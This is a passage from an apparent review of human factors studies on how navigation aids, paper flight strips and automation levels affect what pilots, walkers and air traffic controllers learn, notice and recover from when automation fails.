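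The tour guides were also responding more to the landscape than to the display, so their task only partly counts as interaction. A pilot who points out a lake may not be looking at the map at all. Operators without a window can't point out landmarks, and pilots often can't either, because they see none in cloud and may be too busy in clear weather watching for other aircraft or setting up the avionics.

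### Position on request

Another way to involve travelers is to show them their position only when they ask for it. In 2007, Parush, Ahuvia and Erev tested this with people finding their way through a virtual building. Some saw their position continuously, while others had to request it. Participants also took occasional orientation quizzes during the task. Both position on request and the quizzes led to better knowledge of the building.

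People who have to request their position have an incentive to keep track of it between requests, but nobody checks whether they do. A quiz tests whether people keep track, but if their position is always on the screen, they can work out part of the answer from the display, as participants in the question-answering condition of the Mars studies could.

Showing position on request worked less well outdoors. In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019) sent 64 people, mostly first-year students, through an unfamiliar residential part of Zurich. Each carried a tablet showing a street map with the route highlighted. The route was about 800 meters long, with 14 intersections and six turns.

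The researchers varied two features of the map. Half the participants always saw a blue dot marking their position, while the others had to press a button to see it for ten seconds. The second feature concerned landmarks. Half the participants had to choose three places along the way that were relevant to the route and type in a short description of each. For the other half, the researchers had chosen three landmarks (a house, a pair of flagpoles and a bus stop). As these participants approached each one, the tablet vibrated for five seconds and displayed a description of it. Combining the two features gave four groups of 16.

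At the destination, the experimenter told participants to imagine that they had lost their keys on the way and that their battery was dead. They had to walk back along the same route without the tablet. Each wrong turn counted as an error, and the experimenter called the participant back to the intersection to choose again. Participants had known there would be a second part, but not what it would involve.

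| Landmarks | Position | People who took a wrong turn on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and described by the walker | Always shown | 3 of 16 |
| Chosen and described by the walker | On request | 3 of 16 |
| Announced by the tablet | Always shown | 6 of 16 |
| Announced by the tablet | On request | 10 of 16 |

All 64 people followed the route without a mistake on the way out, but 22 of them made a total of 36 errors on the way back. Measuring errors only on the way out would have shown no difference between the four maps.

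Brügger and colleagues found a significant difference in errors among the four groups (*p* = 0.034). Most of that difference seems to come from the landmark conditions. Six of the 32 people who chose their own landmarks took a wrong turn, compared with 16 of the 32 who received announcements. If the two conditions were equivalent, a gap at least this large would occur less than 2 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

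No such benefit appeared when people had to press a button to see their position. Thirteen of the 32 people in this group took a wrong turn, compared with 9 of the 32 who always saw their position. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the result in the virtual building.

The button may have failed because pressing it was so easy. People who had the button and the announcements pressed it a median of 14 times on a walk of about nine minutes, or once every 40 seconds or so, and hardly had to keep track of their position themselves. People who had the button and chose their own landmarks pressed it a median of three times. Brügger and colleagues suggest that people with nothing else to do used the button far more than they needed to, and that it distracted them from the street. They may also have pressed it more because they were already lost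 more often. We can't tell which explanation is right from this experiment, because people decided for themselves how often to press.

The researchers also suggest that the worst group did badly because its members zoomed, panned and rotated the map so much. But the other group with the button handled the map about as much, and only three of its 16 members took a wrong turn. Handling the map can't have been enough to ruin someone's memory of the route, though it may do more harm when nothing else draws attention back to the street.

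The landmark result is also less clear than the pooled figures suggest. Among people who always saw their position, 3 of 16 went wrong after choosing landmarks and 6 of 16 after receiving announcements, a difference that is common by chance. Most of the evidence comes from the two groups with the button, where the figures were 3 and 10. No group walked the route without either task, so choosing landmarks may have helped people learn, or a vibrating tablet may have interrupted them at the wrong moments. Brügger and colleagues think both happened.

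The people who chose landmarks stopped two or three times to type, but the four groups took about equally long to reach the destination. Each group had 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a delay of half a minute or so. That delay would hardly matter to a pedestrian but could matter a good deal to a pilot on an approach.

The walkers also seem to have shared some of the pilots' overconfidence. Before they turned back, the groups' average ratings of the coming task's difficulty ranged from 2.4 to 3.0, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Afterwards the averages were lower, from 2.1 to 2.4, even though more than a third of the walkers had gone wrong and the experimenter had told them so each time. The group that made the most errors had expected the most difficulty, but the differences between the groups were not statistically reliable.

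### Attention, retrieval or less help?

Someone who points out a lake, answers a quiz or asks for her position is more involved than someone who follows a dot on a map. Involvement could work in several ways, and a designer needs to know which. If it works by drawing attention to the surroundings, any task that makes people look outside should help. If it works through retrieval practice, the task has to make people recall something they can no longer see. If it works because people do more of the navigation themselves, the designer has to remove some of the automation.

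The usual explanation for why navigation aids hurt learning is that they affect attention. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, describe two versions of this explanation. In one, people learn less about the environment because they keep switching their attention between it and the device. In the other, people following turn-by-turn directions don't notice things in plain view because they don't need to. A tour guide has to look at the landscape long enough to say something about it, which should help in either case.

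The three places that people chose in Zurich could have directly helped them at no more than three of the six turns, yet 26 of the 32 people who chose their own got back without a mistake. Perhaps they marked the turns they expected to forget. Or perhaps looking for landmarks made them pay more attention to the whole street, including places they didn't mark. The instruction to choose places relevant to the route could also have helped, because people may have inferred from it that the route was worth learning.

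The landmark studies lack good evidence of where people looked. Brügger and colleagues fitted their participants with eye-tracking glasses, but only 26 of the 64 recordings were usable. Fixation lengths, or how long the eyes rest on one spot, followed much the same pattern in all four groups. The researchers could not systematically work out what people had looked at, so they could not say whether choosing landmarks led anyone to look at the street.

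A simulator study for the US Federal Aviation Administration has better eye-tracking data, which make the answer less simple. In *Usability and Effectiveness of Advanced General Aviation Cockpit Displays* (Williams and Ball, 2004), 24 pilots each flew two flights of about 25 minutes, using two of three setups: conventional instruments, a GPS display, or a GPS display with a moving map. On each flight, the pilots had a paper chart and had to find five listed landmarks, such as lakes and airports, estimate their distance from each one, and watch for other aircraft.

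Pilots held their course more accurately with either electronic display than with conventional instruments. But those who flew once with conventional instruments and once with the moving map spent significantly less time looking outside when they had the map, although they had landmarks to find on both flights. So giving pilots landmarks to find does not guarantee that they will look outside as much with the map as without it.

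Although these pilots looked outside less with the map, they found about as many landmarks as they did without it and spotted other aircraft about as well. In the comparison of the simple GPS display with conventional instruments, pilots found more landmarks with the GPS, which Williams and Ball attribute mainly to better navigation. A pilot who is off course may never come within sight of a landmark, so an aid can help people notice their surroundings by guiding them to the right place. Each comparison involved only eight pilots, though, and some of their eye recordings failed, so the similar results with and without the map aren't strong evidence that it had no effect on what pilots noticed.

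These experiments involved little clear retrieval practice. A tour guide names what is in front of her, and although she might mention a town she passed five minutes ago, the task doesn't require it. The walkers in Zurich described places they were standing next to and weren't asked to recall anything until they had to walk back. Both groups seem to have benefited, so retrieval probably isn't necessary. Composing a description might have its own benefit, as the generation effect would predict. The orientation quizzes in the virtual building are the best candidate for retrieval practice, because people usually can't see the entrance when they have to say which way it lies.

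It would be easy to test whether attention or retrieval matters. One group of pilots could point out each feature as it came into view, while another named the last feature they had passed once it was out of sight. When the map goes off, the second group should do better if retrieval matters, but the two groups should do equally well if only attention does.

The evidence for giving people less help is mixed. The tour guides kept all of their help and still learned the route, so people can learn without giving up any automation. The walkers in Zurich who had to press a button to see their position had slightly less help and learned no more. The results for the pilots who had only a paper chart, and for the people in the virtual building who had to request their position, do favor less help. These results may differ because withholding information works only if people then work out their position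 themselves. A pilot with only a chart has to do this, but a walker who can press a button whenever she likes does not. The Zurich experiment set no limit on the number of requests, and a limit might have changed the result.

Giving people less help could matter more over years than over a single trip, because they may lose skills they don't use. The Flight Safety Foundation reported on a later study, also led by Casner, in which 16 airline pilots flew routine and nonroutine flights. Their instrument scanning and manual control stayed strong, even among those who said they seldom practiced. But pilots who relied heavily on automation became less proficient in some of the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pointing out lakes might help a pilot learn the day's route but might not restore that skill.

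Data from everyday GPS users fit the same idea but can't establish it. Across two studies with 249 people in total, Topete and colleagues found that those who felt more dependent on GPS reported a poorer sense of direction. In the in-person study, they also did worse on a test of learning a new environment. Relying on GPS may weaken the ability to navigate, but poor navigators also have more reason to rely on it. Participants reported using GPS less in places they knew well, so many seem to adjust their reliance to what they already know.

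### When the map is wrong

All the experiments where people had to manage without the aid used the most obvious kind of failure, in which the map went off and everyone knew it. A pilot in that position has to navigate from memory, and pointing out landmarks beforehand evidently helps, but she doesn't have to discover that something is wrong.

Real navigation aids can stop working or show the wrong position. According to SKYbrary's *Using GNSS as a VFR Navigation Tool*, a page about satellite navigation on an aviation safety site, a device may become unusable or unreliable because of a flat battery, a software error or a mistake in what the pilot entered. A flat battery leaves the pilot without a map, as in the experiments. With a software error, the map might keep showing a position that looks normal but is several miles off.

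Some mistakes are easy to see on a moving map. If a pilot misspells a waypoint, the route may bend toward a place she didn't mean to go, which is much easier to notice on a map than in a list of names. She can catch that error by looking at the display because the position it shows is still correct. If the position is wrong, everything on the display may still be consistent, so she needs to check it against something outside the display.

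A landmark task can lead the pilot to compare the map with the view outside, but this depends on which she looks at first. Suppose the map is wrong by six miles and shows a lake on her left. If she first recognizes a town outside by its large stadium and then searches for it on the map, she will find it in the wrong place. If she first reads the lake's name off the map and then looks left for water, she may well find a different lake and point it out to her passenger. She has then done the tour guide's job but become more confident in a false position. The tour-guide experiment didn't distinguish these two orders, and didn't need to, because its map was right.

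The size of the error matters as well. The pilots whom Williams and Ball tested misjudged their distance from landmarks by between two and slightly more than three nautical miles, whichever display they used. Suppose a pilot's typical error is 2.5 miles, and a faulty GPS puts her aircraft *s* miles too close to a lake. The disagreement between her estimate and the map is then:

disagreement = *s* + her own error

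She can't infer anything from a disagreement of two or three miles, since she often makes errors that large when the map is right. She could detect *s* only if it were around five miles, or twice her typical error. If she checked five landmarks and her errors were independent, the typical error of the average would fall to 2.5/√5, or about 1.1 miles, and she might detect a shift of a little over two miles. That is optimistic, because someone who judges one distance too short is likely to do the same with the next, and a shift that brings her closer to one landmark on the map may take her farther from another. Flying directly over an airport is a much better check, since she doesn't have to estimate any distance.

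This arithmetic can help her only if she makes the comparison, and the pilots in the simulator mostly didn't. One of their landmarks was a lake within half a mile of an airport whose location was already in the GPS. The display continuously showed the distance to the airport, which was almost the same as the distance to the lake. After the pilots sighted the lake, they estimated its distance without using that number. This kept their judgment independent of the display, as a check requires. But an independent judgment exposes an error only if someone compares it with the display, and a pilot who never does so could name all five landmarks while the GPS was off by miles.

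Missing information is even harder to catch. The moving map that Williams and Ball tested could also show nearby aircraft, but only those carrying equipment that broadcast their position. Pilots around Bethel, Alaska, who used such displays told researchers that aircraft without the equipment had sometimes surprised them. A pilot whose task is to look outside for each aircraft shown on the screen can do it perfectly and never see the one that isn't shown. To find that one, she would have to search the sky before checking the display, which also gives her the best chance of noticing a wrong position.

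So the tour-guide result supports a claim about losing the signal, but whether pilots would notice a wrong position remains untested. A simulator experiment could test this with little new equipment by shifting the displayed position a few miles partway through a flight and recording how long pilots took to notice. One group would only watch the map, another would point out features in any way they liked, and a third would have to name each feature from the view outside before finding it on the map. If the second group took as long as the first, pointing out landmarks would still prepare pilots well for a blank screen, but they would need the third group's routine to catch a false position.

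## Air traffic controllers: handling flight strips, and controlling against monitoring

Pointing out lakes to a passenger was an extra task for the pilots, but air traffic controllers had a similar task built into their job. They kept a paper strip for each aircraft and updated it by hand. When engineers planned to automate this work, psychologists disagreed about whether controllers would lose track of the traffic.

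### What controllers did with a strip

En route controllers handle aircraft cruising between airports, and each looks after a block of airspace called a sector. In the early 1990s, an American en route controller worked with a radar display, a radio, a telephone and a stack of flight progress strips. A computer printed each strip from the flight plan before the aircraft arrived. The strip held up to 31 pieces of information, including the call sign, aircraft type, assigned altitude and route.

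The controller put each strip in a plastic holder and stacked the holders beside the radar, usually in order of arrival time. When an aircraft entered her sector, she moved its strip from the bay for expected flights to the bay for active ones. If she cleared the aircraft to a lower altitude, she crossed out the old figure and wrote the new one underneath. She could reorder the strips as the traffic changed, or offset one from its neighbors as a reminder that the flight needed attention.

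Some of this work was compulsory because the strip was a legal record of the flight. Controllers had to write on it whether or not writing helped them.

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by radio and use paper strips only to record what they have said or plan to do. Marking a strip doesn't move an aircraft, so handling strips counts as interacting with world-state information, but the people doing it also control the aircraft.

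### Hopkin's argument

The psychologist V. David Hopkin argued in the late 1980s that this routine work helped controllers understand the traffic. He wrote in 1989 that a controller who offsets a strip remembers why, partly because the action was her own idea. If a computer posts, moves and updates the strips, the display shows the same facts, but she has done nothing with them. Hopkin expected this to weaken her mental picture of the traffic.

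*Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control* (Vortac, Edwards and colleagues, 1994) collects further reasons to expect that handling strips helps controllers. One is the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves. Another is that a controller who decides where a strip belongs has to compare flights, and may notice that two are at the same altitude or that one is running late. A heavily marked strip also looks different from its neighbors, so it should be easier to find and a better reminder. When other researchers cataloged controllers' memory aids in 1992, the three most common were arranging, offsetting and marking strips.

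The argument against Hopkin's view is that handling strips takes time and attention. A controller writing on a strip isn't looking at the radar, and many of her marks record things she already knows.

### Strips that controllers could only look at

Vortac and colleagues tested the argument with 20 instructors at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) academy in Oklahoma City. The instructors were qualified en route controllers with an average of 6.7 years' experience, though they had last worked live traffic about 17 months earlier. (O. U. Vortac was a joint pen name for the psychologists Francis Durso, Scott Gronlund and Stephan Lewandowsky.)

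Ten of the instructors, chosen at random, used flight strips as usual. For the other ten, the researchers printed only 4 of the 31 pieces of information on the strips, glued the strip holders together and forbade the instructors to touch them. This restricted group could still call up the missing details with the keyboard. The researchers intended the restriction to be more severe than any automation the FAA was planning.

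Each instructor worked two simulated traffic scenarios of about half an hour. In the second, the normal group marked or changed their strips an average of 127 times, about once every 14 seconds. Sixteen minutes in, the experimenters paused the traffic, turned the instructors away from the radar and gave them a blank map of the sector. The normal group put 63 percent of the aircraft in the right places and the restricted group 75 percent. When the right call sign was also required, the figures were 30 and 44 percent. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but both were in the opposite direction from Hopkin's prediction.

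The instructors then saw the call signs and filled in other details from memory. For aircraft still on the radar, the normal group recalled 23 percent of the altitudes and the restricted group 25 percent. Both groups recalled 11 percent of the routes.

Vortac and colleagues also tested whether controllers remembered to do things later. Three times in the second scenario, a pilot who hadn't yet reached the sector made a request, such as for a lower altitude. The instructor had to tell the pilot to stand by, and then remember the request when the aircraft arrived. The restricted group remembered more of the requests (*p* ≈ 0.03) and tended to grant them sooner (*p* = 0.07). From Hopkin's argument, one would expect the normal group to do better, because they could mark or offset the strip.

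The last test concerned planning. During the pause, the instructors looked at the radar again and drew the path they expected each aircraft to take over the next ten minutes. The researchers compared the drawings with what the instructors did when the traffic resumed. They used five aircraft per instructor and left out those whose starting direction the instructor had drawn wrongly.

| Group | Planned a turn and made it | Planned a turn but didn't make it | Made an unplanned turn | Neither planned nor made a turn |
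|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal strips | 14 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Restricted strips | 16 | 3 | 4 | 13 |

The restricted group had foreseen 16 of the 20 turns they made, and the normal group 14 of 27. Most of this difference comes from the normal group's 13 unplanned turns, so it may not show that the restricted group planned better. A controller might make an unplanned turn because she had planned badly or because she noticed a need for it as the traffic developed. The first scenario gives some support to the second explanation. When it ended, the restricted group had an average of 1.1 more route changes still to make than the normal group, so they may have been slower to turn aircraft. Vortac and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

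Otherwise, the groups performed about equally well. An expert who watched them work gave them similar ratings, and their briefings were equally complete when he asked them to hand the sector over to a colleague.

It isn't clear why the restricted group remembered more requests. Vortac and colleagues suggest that freedom from the paperwork let the controllers think further ahead. But people with attention to spare should also answer the telephone sooner, and the restricted group took longer, averaging 27.7 seconds against 23.1 for the normal group. This result doesn't support their explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the difference was also within the range of chance.

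### No strips at all

Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996), in *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, went further and took the strips away. Twenty working controllers at the FAA's Atlanta Center handled simulated traffic in a busy sector they knew. Each worked one 25-minute scenario with strips and one with only a notepad.

| Average per scenario | With strips | Without strips |
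|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching the radar | 14.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes |
| Flight plans called up by keyboard | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Time to grant a pilot's request | 24 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Control actions left to do at the end | 18.9 | 17.0 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in the delay in granting requests was only just significant. The controllers reported about the same workload with the notepad as with the strips, and an expert found no difference in their performance. Eleven preferred the notepad and nine preferred the strips.

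So the strips had taken nearly five minutes away from watching the radar in each scenario. Yet several controllers believed they had less time for the radar without the strips. Like the pilots with moving maps, they misjudged how their tools affected their attention.

Albright and colleagues found that controllers looked at the radar more, and suggested that this could give them a better mental picture. But they didn't test what the controllers remembered, and Hopkin disputed that looking is enough.

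Albright and colleagues favor the explanation that controllers in Atlanta took longer to grant requests without strips because calling up a flight plan with a keyboard is slower than reading it off a strip. A controller there could respond at once if she had the facts. In the earlier experiment, requests had to wait until the aircraft arrived, so they tested memory, and controllers with restricted strips were, if anything, quicker. If this explanation is right, removing the strips in Atlanta deprived controllers of quick access to information, which they could have kept without writing anything. The researchers suggest that it might be better to keep the strips and drop the requirement to mark them.

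### How Hopkin's defenders can answer

The first experiment had ten people in each group, so a standard test would detect a benefit as large as the average generation effect only about one time in seven. The failure to find better recall in the normal group is therefore weak evidence that handling strips doesn't help memory. Small groups don't explain the result for delayed requests as easily, because there the restricted group did reliably better.

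The recall test also didn't cover most of what the controllers had written. The researchers scored each recalled altitude against the aircraft's altitude on entering the sector, which was already printed on the strip. If a controller had cleared the aircraft to a new altitude and written it down, the generation effect would help her remember the new altitude, but probably not the printed one, which she had only read. It would have been fairer to ask controllers for the latest altitude they had assigned, and why.

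Half an hour may be too short to show how automation would affect controllers over a career. Everyone in these experiments had learned to control traffic with strips, and their habits of comparing flights may have helped them perform well for a short time without strips. A trainee who has never arranged a strip might not develop those habits. On the other hand, the restricted instructors were using an unfamiliar setup, so practice could have improved their results.

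A more serious gap is that nothing failed in either experiment. The radar stayed on and the computer's flight data were correct, so nobody had to control traffic from memory. Ron Longley, a manager in Britain's air traffic service, told FlightGlobal that, unlike the display, paper strips can't crash. If the radar goes blank, an up-to-date stack of strips still shows each aircraft's route and last assigned altitude. That is a good reason to keep a separate record, but the strips would be just as useful as a backup if a printer updated them instead of the controller.

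Even the controllers with glued strips still decided where each aircraft should go, told its pilot and heard the pilot read the instruction back. Writing the new altitude on a strip may add little to that, but it could add much more for someone who makes no decisions.

### Controlling traffic against watching it

In the 1990s, American aviation planners were considering Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and eventually keep their own distance from other aircraft, while controllers would mostly monitor. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) simulated this change with 18 controllers, who either controlled the traffic or monitored it while pilots kept their aircraft apart. Traffic was moderate or heavy, and the controllers had to detect conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together.

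Controllers detected conflicts less well when monitoring than when controlling, and less well in heavy traffic. This matters because a monitor's main job is to notice when aircraft are about to lose separation. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft.

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, had already examined what controllers know about traffic they only monitor. They trained 16 controllers from 12 American centers on an invented sector, and each controller then worked four half-hour scenarios. In two scenarios, they controlled the traffic as usual. In the other two, they watched traffic that an expert had controlled earlier, with no pilots to talk to and no data to enter. New aircraft arrived about once a minute in heavy traffic and once every two minutes in light traffic.

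An experimenter telephoned the controller about every five minutes with a question. Half the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and half were about the future, such as which would reach a certain point first. The radar stayed on, and the researchers measured how long the controller took to answer.

Controllers answered questions about the present about equally fast when they were directing light traffic, directing heavy traffic or monitoring light traffic, but took roughly twice as long when they were monitoring heavy traffic. Questions about the future showed no such effect. This is odd if the monitoring controllers had lost situation awareness altogether, since predicting where aircraft will be depends on knowing where they are.

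Being busy doesn't explain why the controllers took longer to find the facts when they were monitoring than when they were controlling. In heavy traffic, they picked up the telephone sooner when monitoring, and they also rated their workload lower.

Two details of the method weaken the finding. Willems and Truitt analyzed the answers as though they came from 48 people, but 16 people had each answered three questions of each type. Even if a person's three answers were no more informative than one, the difference between monitoring and controlling in heavy traffic would still have a *p* value of about 0.01. The second problem is harder to fix, because each condition seems to have had its own traffic and questions, so three awkward questions in the heavy-traffic monitoring scenario could account for part of the delay.

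The controllers also did better on a separate memory test after controlling than after monitoring. At the end of each scenario, they saw the aircraft's positions without labels and had to match the labels to the aircraft. They matched more labels correctly in light traffic than in heavy traffic, but on this test the harm from monitoring didn't detectably depend on how busy the sector was.

The controllers did not notice the loss, and rated their own awareness about equally high whether they had controlled the traffic or only monitored it. Their eye movements did differ slightly. In heavy traffic, they looked from one radar object to another in a more predictable order when monitoring than when controlling. Willems and Truitt suspect that controllers let events on the screen draw their attention when monitoring, but look for the information they need when controlling.

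Willems and Truitt present their study partly as a test of Hopkin's ideas, and they mention his proposal to give monitors an extra task to keep them involved. But their experiment compared control with monitoring, which removed decisions, conversations with pilots and keyboard entries all at once. Metzger and Parasuraman's comparison has the same limit. Both experiments show that taking control away from controllers can do harm, but not whether an extra task would undo it.

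### Acting on aircraft without steering them

Pop, Stearman, Kazi and Durso tried such a remedy in 2012. They trained 16 Georgia Tech undergraduates for six weeks on a simulator of future air traffic control. The students then spent four weeks monitoring flow corridors, which are lanes for streams of aircraft that use automatic equipment to avoid one another. They had to notice when that equipment failed. In the "engaged" condition, they also had to act on the aircraft symbols on the screen, but these actions did not steer the aircraft.

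This study comes closer than any of the strip or Free Flight studies to testing interaction alone. Both groups of scenarios required monitoring, and the engaged condition also required students to respond but gave them no additional control. The task also included real automation failures for the students to catch.

Students generally got worse at monitoring as a session went on (a vigilance decrement), but those in the engaged condition showed no significant decline after extended practice. Interaction seems to have kept people alert, but only once they were used to it. Before that, the extra task may have used as much attention as it helped sustain.

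If practice matters this much, short experiments could easily miss the benefit of interaction. Participants in the Mars experiments had little practice, and the Atlanta controllers had no chance to get used to working without strips.

The result needs a larger test. It comes from 16 students, and a decline that is significant in one condition but not in another may still be about the same size in both. The experiment also doesn't show why acting on the symbols helped. It may have made students look at each aircraft, or only kept them awake. Adding a group that pressed a key at the same rate, but in a task unrelated to the aircraft, would help separate these explanations.

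Controllers have to detect a failure and then take over. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Munyung and colleagues in which supervisors answered questions about the task at regular intervals. When the automation failed, these supervisors had lower peaks in workload, but they controlled the traffic no better afterwards. This doesn't contradict Pop and colleagues, who measured how well people noticed failures. Answering questions may keep supervisors familiar with the traffic but give them no practice in directing it.

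Badea and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Mercer and colleagues, which found that controllers had better situation awareness when they helped detect conflicts, even if a computer resolved them. Detecting conflicts requires controllers to compare aircraft with one another, as arranging strips once did. The work is also useful, so controllers have less reason to treat it as a chore.

Badea and colleagues added invented aircraft, drawn in blue, to the radar. A computer controlled all the real traffic, and the supervisor had to guide the invented aircraft through the sector without letting them conflict with any others. She therefore had to keep track of real aircraft that she didn't control. At some point the automation failed, and she had to take over the real traffic.

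Participants said they concentrated better and felt less bored with the invented aircraft, but some found them distracting. These are self-reports, and in other studies controllers and pilots have judged their own awareness poorly. Badea and colleagues warn that the distraction might compromise safety, and they recommend tests with professional controllers over a longer period.

They took the idea from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage so that screeners see threats more often. This gives screeners practice at spotting weapons, which is what they must do with real ones. The air traffic version has a weakness, because steering invented aircraft gives supervisors practice at steering, which should help after a failure, but not at noticing that the automation has made a mistake. Invented automation errors would match the airport method more closely,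 provided that supervisors could learn at once which errors were real.

### Which kinds of handling were clerical

Controllers handled strips in several ways, and there is no reason to expect all of these to build the same knowledge. An action can be considered clerical if the computer could have done it with data it already had or had just been given. It is informative if the controller first had to work out something about the traffic, or record something the computer didn't have.

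| What the controller does | What she must know or decide first | Probable type |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a strip to the active bay when the aircraft arrives | That the aircraft has entered the sector | Clerical |
| Writes down an altitude she has just assigned | Nothing beyond the instruction she gave | Clerical, if the computer also has the altitude |
| Notes a heading given by radio or a report of turbulence | What the pilot or controller said | Informative as a record |
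| Reorders strips to match the traffic | How the flights relate to one another | Informative |
| Offsets a strip as a reminder | That this flight will need something later | Informative |

The notepads in Atlanta give some idea of what controllers choose to write down when they don't have to. Four of the 20 wrote nothing. The others most often noted headings, then speeds, then the location of turbulence. They mostly recorded changeable details that a printed flight plan wouldn't reliably show, rather than recreating the strips. This suggests that much of the ordinary marking served the legal record more than the controller.

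This division could also plausibly explain why restricting the strips did so little harm. The glue prevented both clerical and informative handling, so the instructors may have lost some useful reminders but gained time they had been spending on paperwork. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers never removed one kind of handling without the other, and the results would look much the same if neither kind had mattered.

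A clerical action can still help the person who performs it. The students who monitored flow corridors could respond to an aircraft symbol without judging the traffic, and with practice this seems to have helped them stay alert. Even when a controller learns nothing from an action about how two flights relate, it may make her look at both. Clerical entries can also help other people, since a colleague who takes over the sector needs to know what altitude she assigned.

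Designers now face this choice in practice because the United States is replacing paper strips in airport towers. According to FedScoop's *A look at the digital flight strip system used by the FAA* (2026), the digital system was going live at the country's largest airports in July 2026, and its developer aimed to add another dozen by the end of the year. AVweb's *Electronic Flight Strips Introduced at DCA Tower* reports that Washington's Reagan National has switched to electronic strips.

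Electronic strips allow a comparison that glue and paper didn't. In a simulator, the computer could post and update every strip for all controllers. One group would only read the strips, another would also arrange and offset them, and a third would retype each altitude by hand. Partway through, the experimenters could freeze one aircraft's displayed altitude while the aircraft kept climbing. If Hopkin is right, both groups who handle the strips should notice the error sooner than the group who only read them. If only informative handling matters, the controllers who arrange their strips should notice first, and those who retype altitudes should do no better than those who only read.

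## When a decision aid breaks down: involvement and recovery in simulated control tasks

The controllers who monitored heavy traffic found facts more slowly than those who directed it, but the delay did little harm because nothing broke down in those experiments. The same delay could be far more harmful when the automation stops working and a person has to take over.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific in the 1980s. One of its engines was gradually losing power, and the pilot didn't notice because the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

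This is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies trace it to three causes: poor monitoring, because people lose vigilance or trust the machine too much; too little feedback from the machine; and lower engagement, because the machine does the work. Kaber and Endsley add that people lose manual skills they don't use. Designers need to know which cause is at work, because adding information to a screen might fix poor feedback but won't help an operator who can already see all the facts and has no reason to think about them.

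Experimenters vary the level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. They then take the machine away and see how well the person does the task alone.

### Choosing a route with and without an expert system

In their 1995 paper, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control in a car navigation task. People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make recommendations.

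| Level of control | What the expert system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Recommends an option | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides, and acts if the person agrees | Consents or refuses |
| Monitored AI | Decides, and acts unless the person objects | Can veto the decision |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Watches |

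The expert system then broke down, and everyone had to make decisions without it. Endsley and Kiris measured how long those decisions took and used freeze probes to find out what people knew.

Automation reduced people's comprehension of the situation (level 2 of situation awareness) but not their perception of the facts (level 1). People who had watched the expert system do everything could report what was on the screen about as well as people who had made their own decisions, but they were less able to say what it meant for the journey. Comprehension fell most under full automation and less at intermediate levels, where people still had some part in the decision. Decision times after the breakdown showed a similar pattern, with slower decisions where awareness was lower.

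Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the difference between the groups was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route must compare the facts with one another and with where she wants to go, but when a program chooses, she can read every fact without making those comparisons. The researchers reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. All the groups could see the same information, so a lack of feedback couldn't explain the difference. The groups could also report that information about equally well, so the people under full automation had evidently not stopped looking at the screen, as they might have if they were bored or complacent.

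The explanation is plausible, but ruling out two alternatives leaves others open. People who made their own decisions may have spent longer with the facts. If so, watchers who studied the screen for as long might have understood it equally well. Watchers may also have seen no point in working out what the facts meant, since nothing depended on their conclusions. A designer could address that by making something depend on their conclusions, without changing who controls the car.

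The groups' difference in practice is a bigger problem for the claim about recovery. The breakdown changed nothing for the manual group, who were already making decisions themselves, but the people under full automation had to resume a task they hadn't been doing. They might have been slow at first even with a perfect understanding of the situation, so the link between low awareness and slow decisions doesn't show that low awareness caused the slowness.

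The active processing explanation also doesn't specify which activity matters. A person who navigates for herself thinks of possible routes, picks one and follows it. Any of these activities might keep her ready to take over, and the five levels of control didn't fully separate them.

### Ten ways to divide a task

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, did separate them. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper appears to describe the same experiment.

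The task resembled a video game. Boxes of different colors and sizes moved toward the center of a screen at different speeds. Participants earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalized for those that reached the center. They got no credit for partly eliminating a box, and there were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so they needed a strategy.

Thirty university students each completed four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation dropped out three times at random, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student about the state of the task.

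| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action Support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes handled |
| 3. Batch Processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes handled; poor recovery |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Person | Both | Fewer boxes handled than at levels 2 and 3 |
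| 5. Decision Support | Both | Person | Computer | Fewer boxes handled than at levels 2 and 3 |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Fewer boxes handled than at levels 2 and 3; better comprehension |
| 7. Rigid System | Computer | Person | Computer | Few boxes missed |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Computer | Computer | Fewer boxes handled than at levels 2 and 3; few missed; better comprehension; poor recovery |
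| 9. Supervisory Control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better comprehension |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better comprehension |

The person and the computer shared the monitoring at levels 2 to 9, while at level 10 the computer did it alone.

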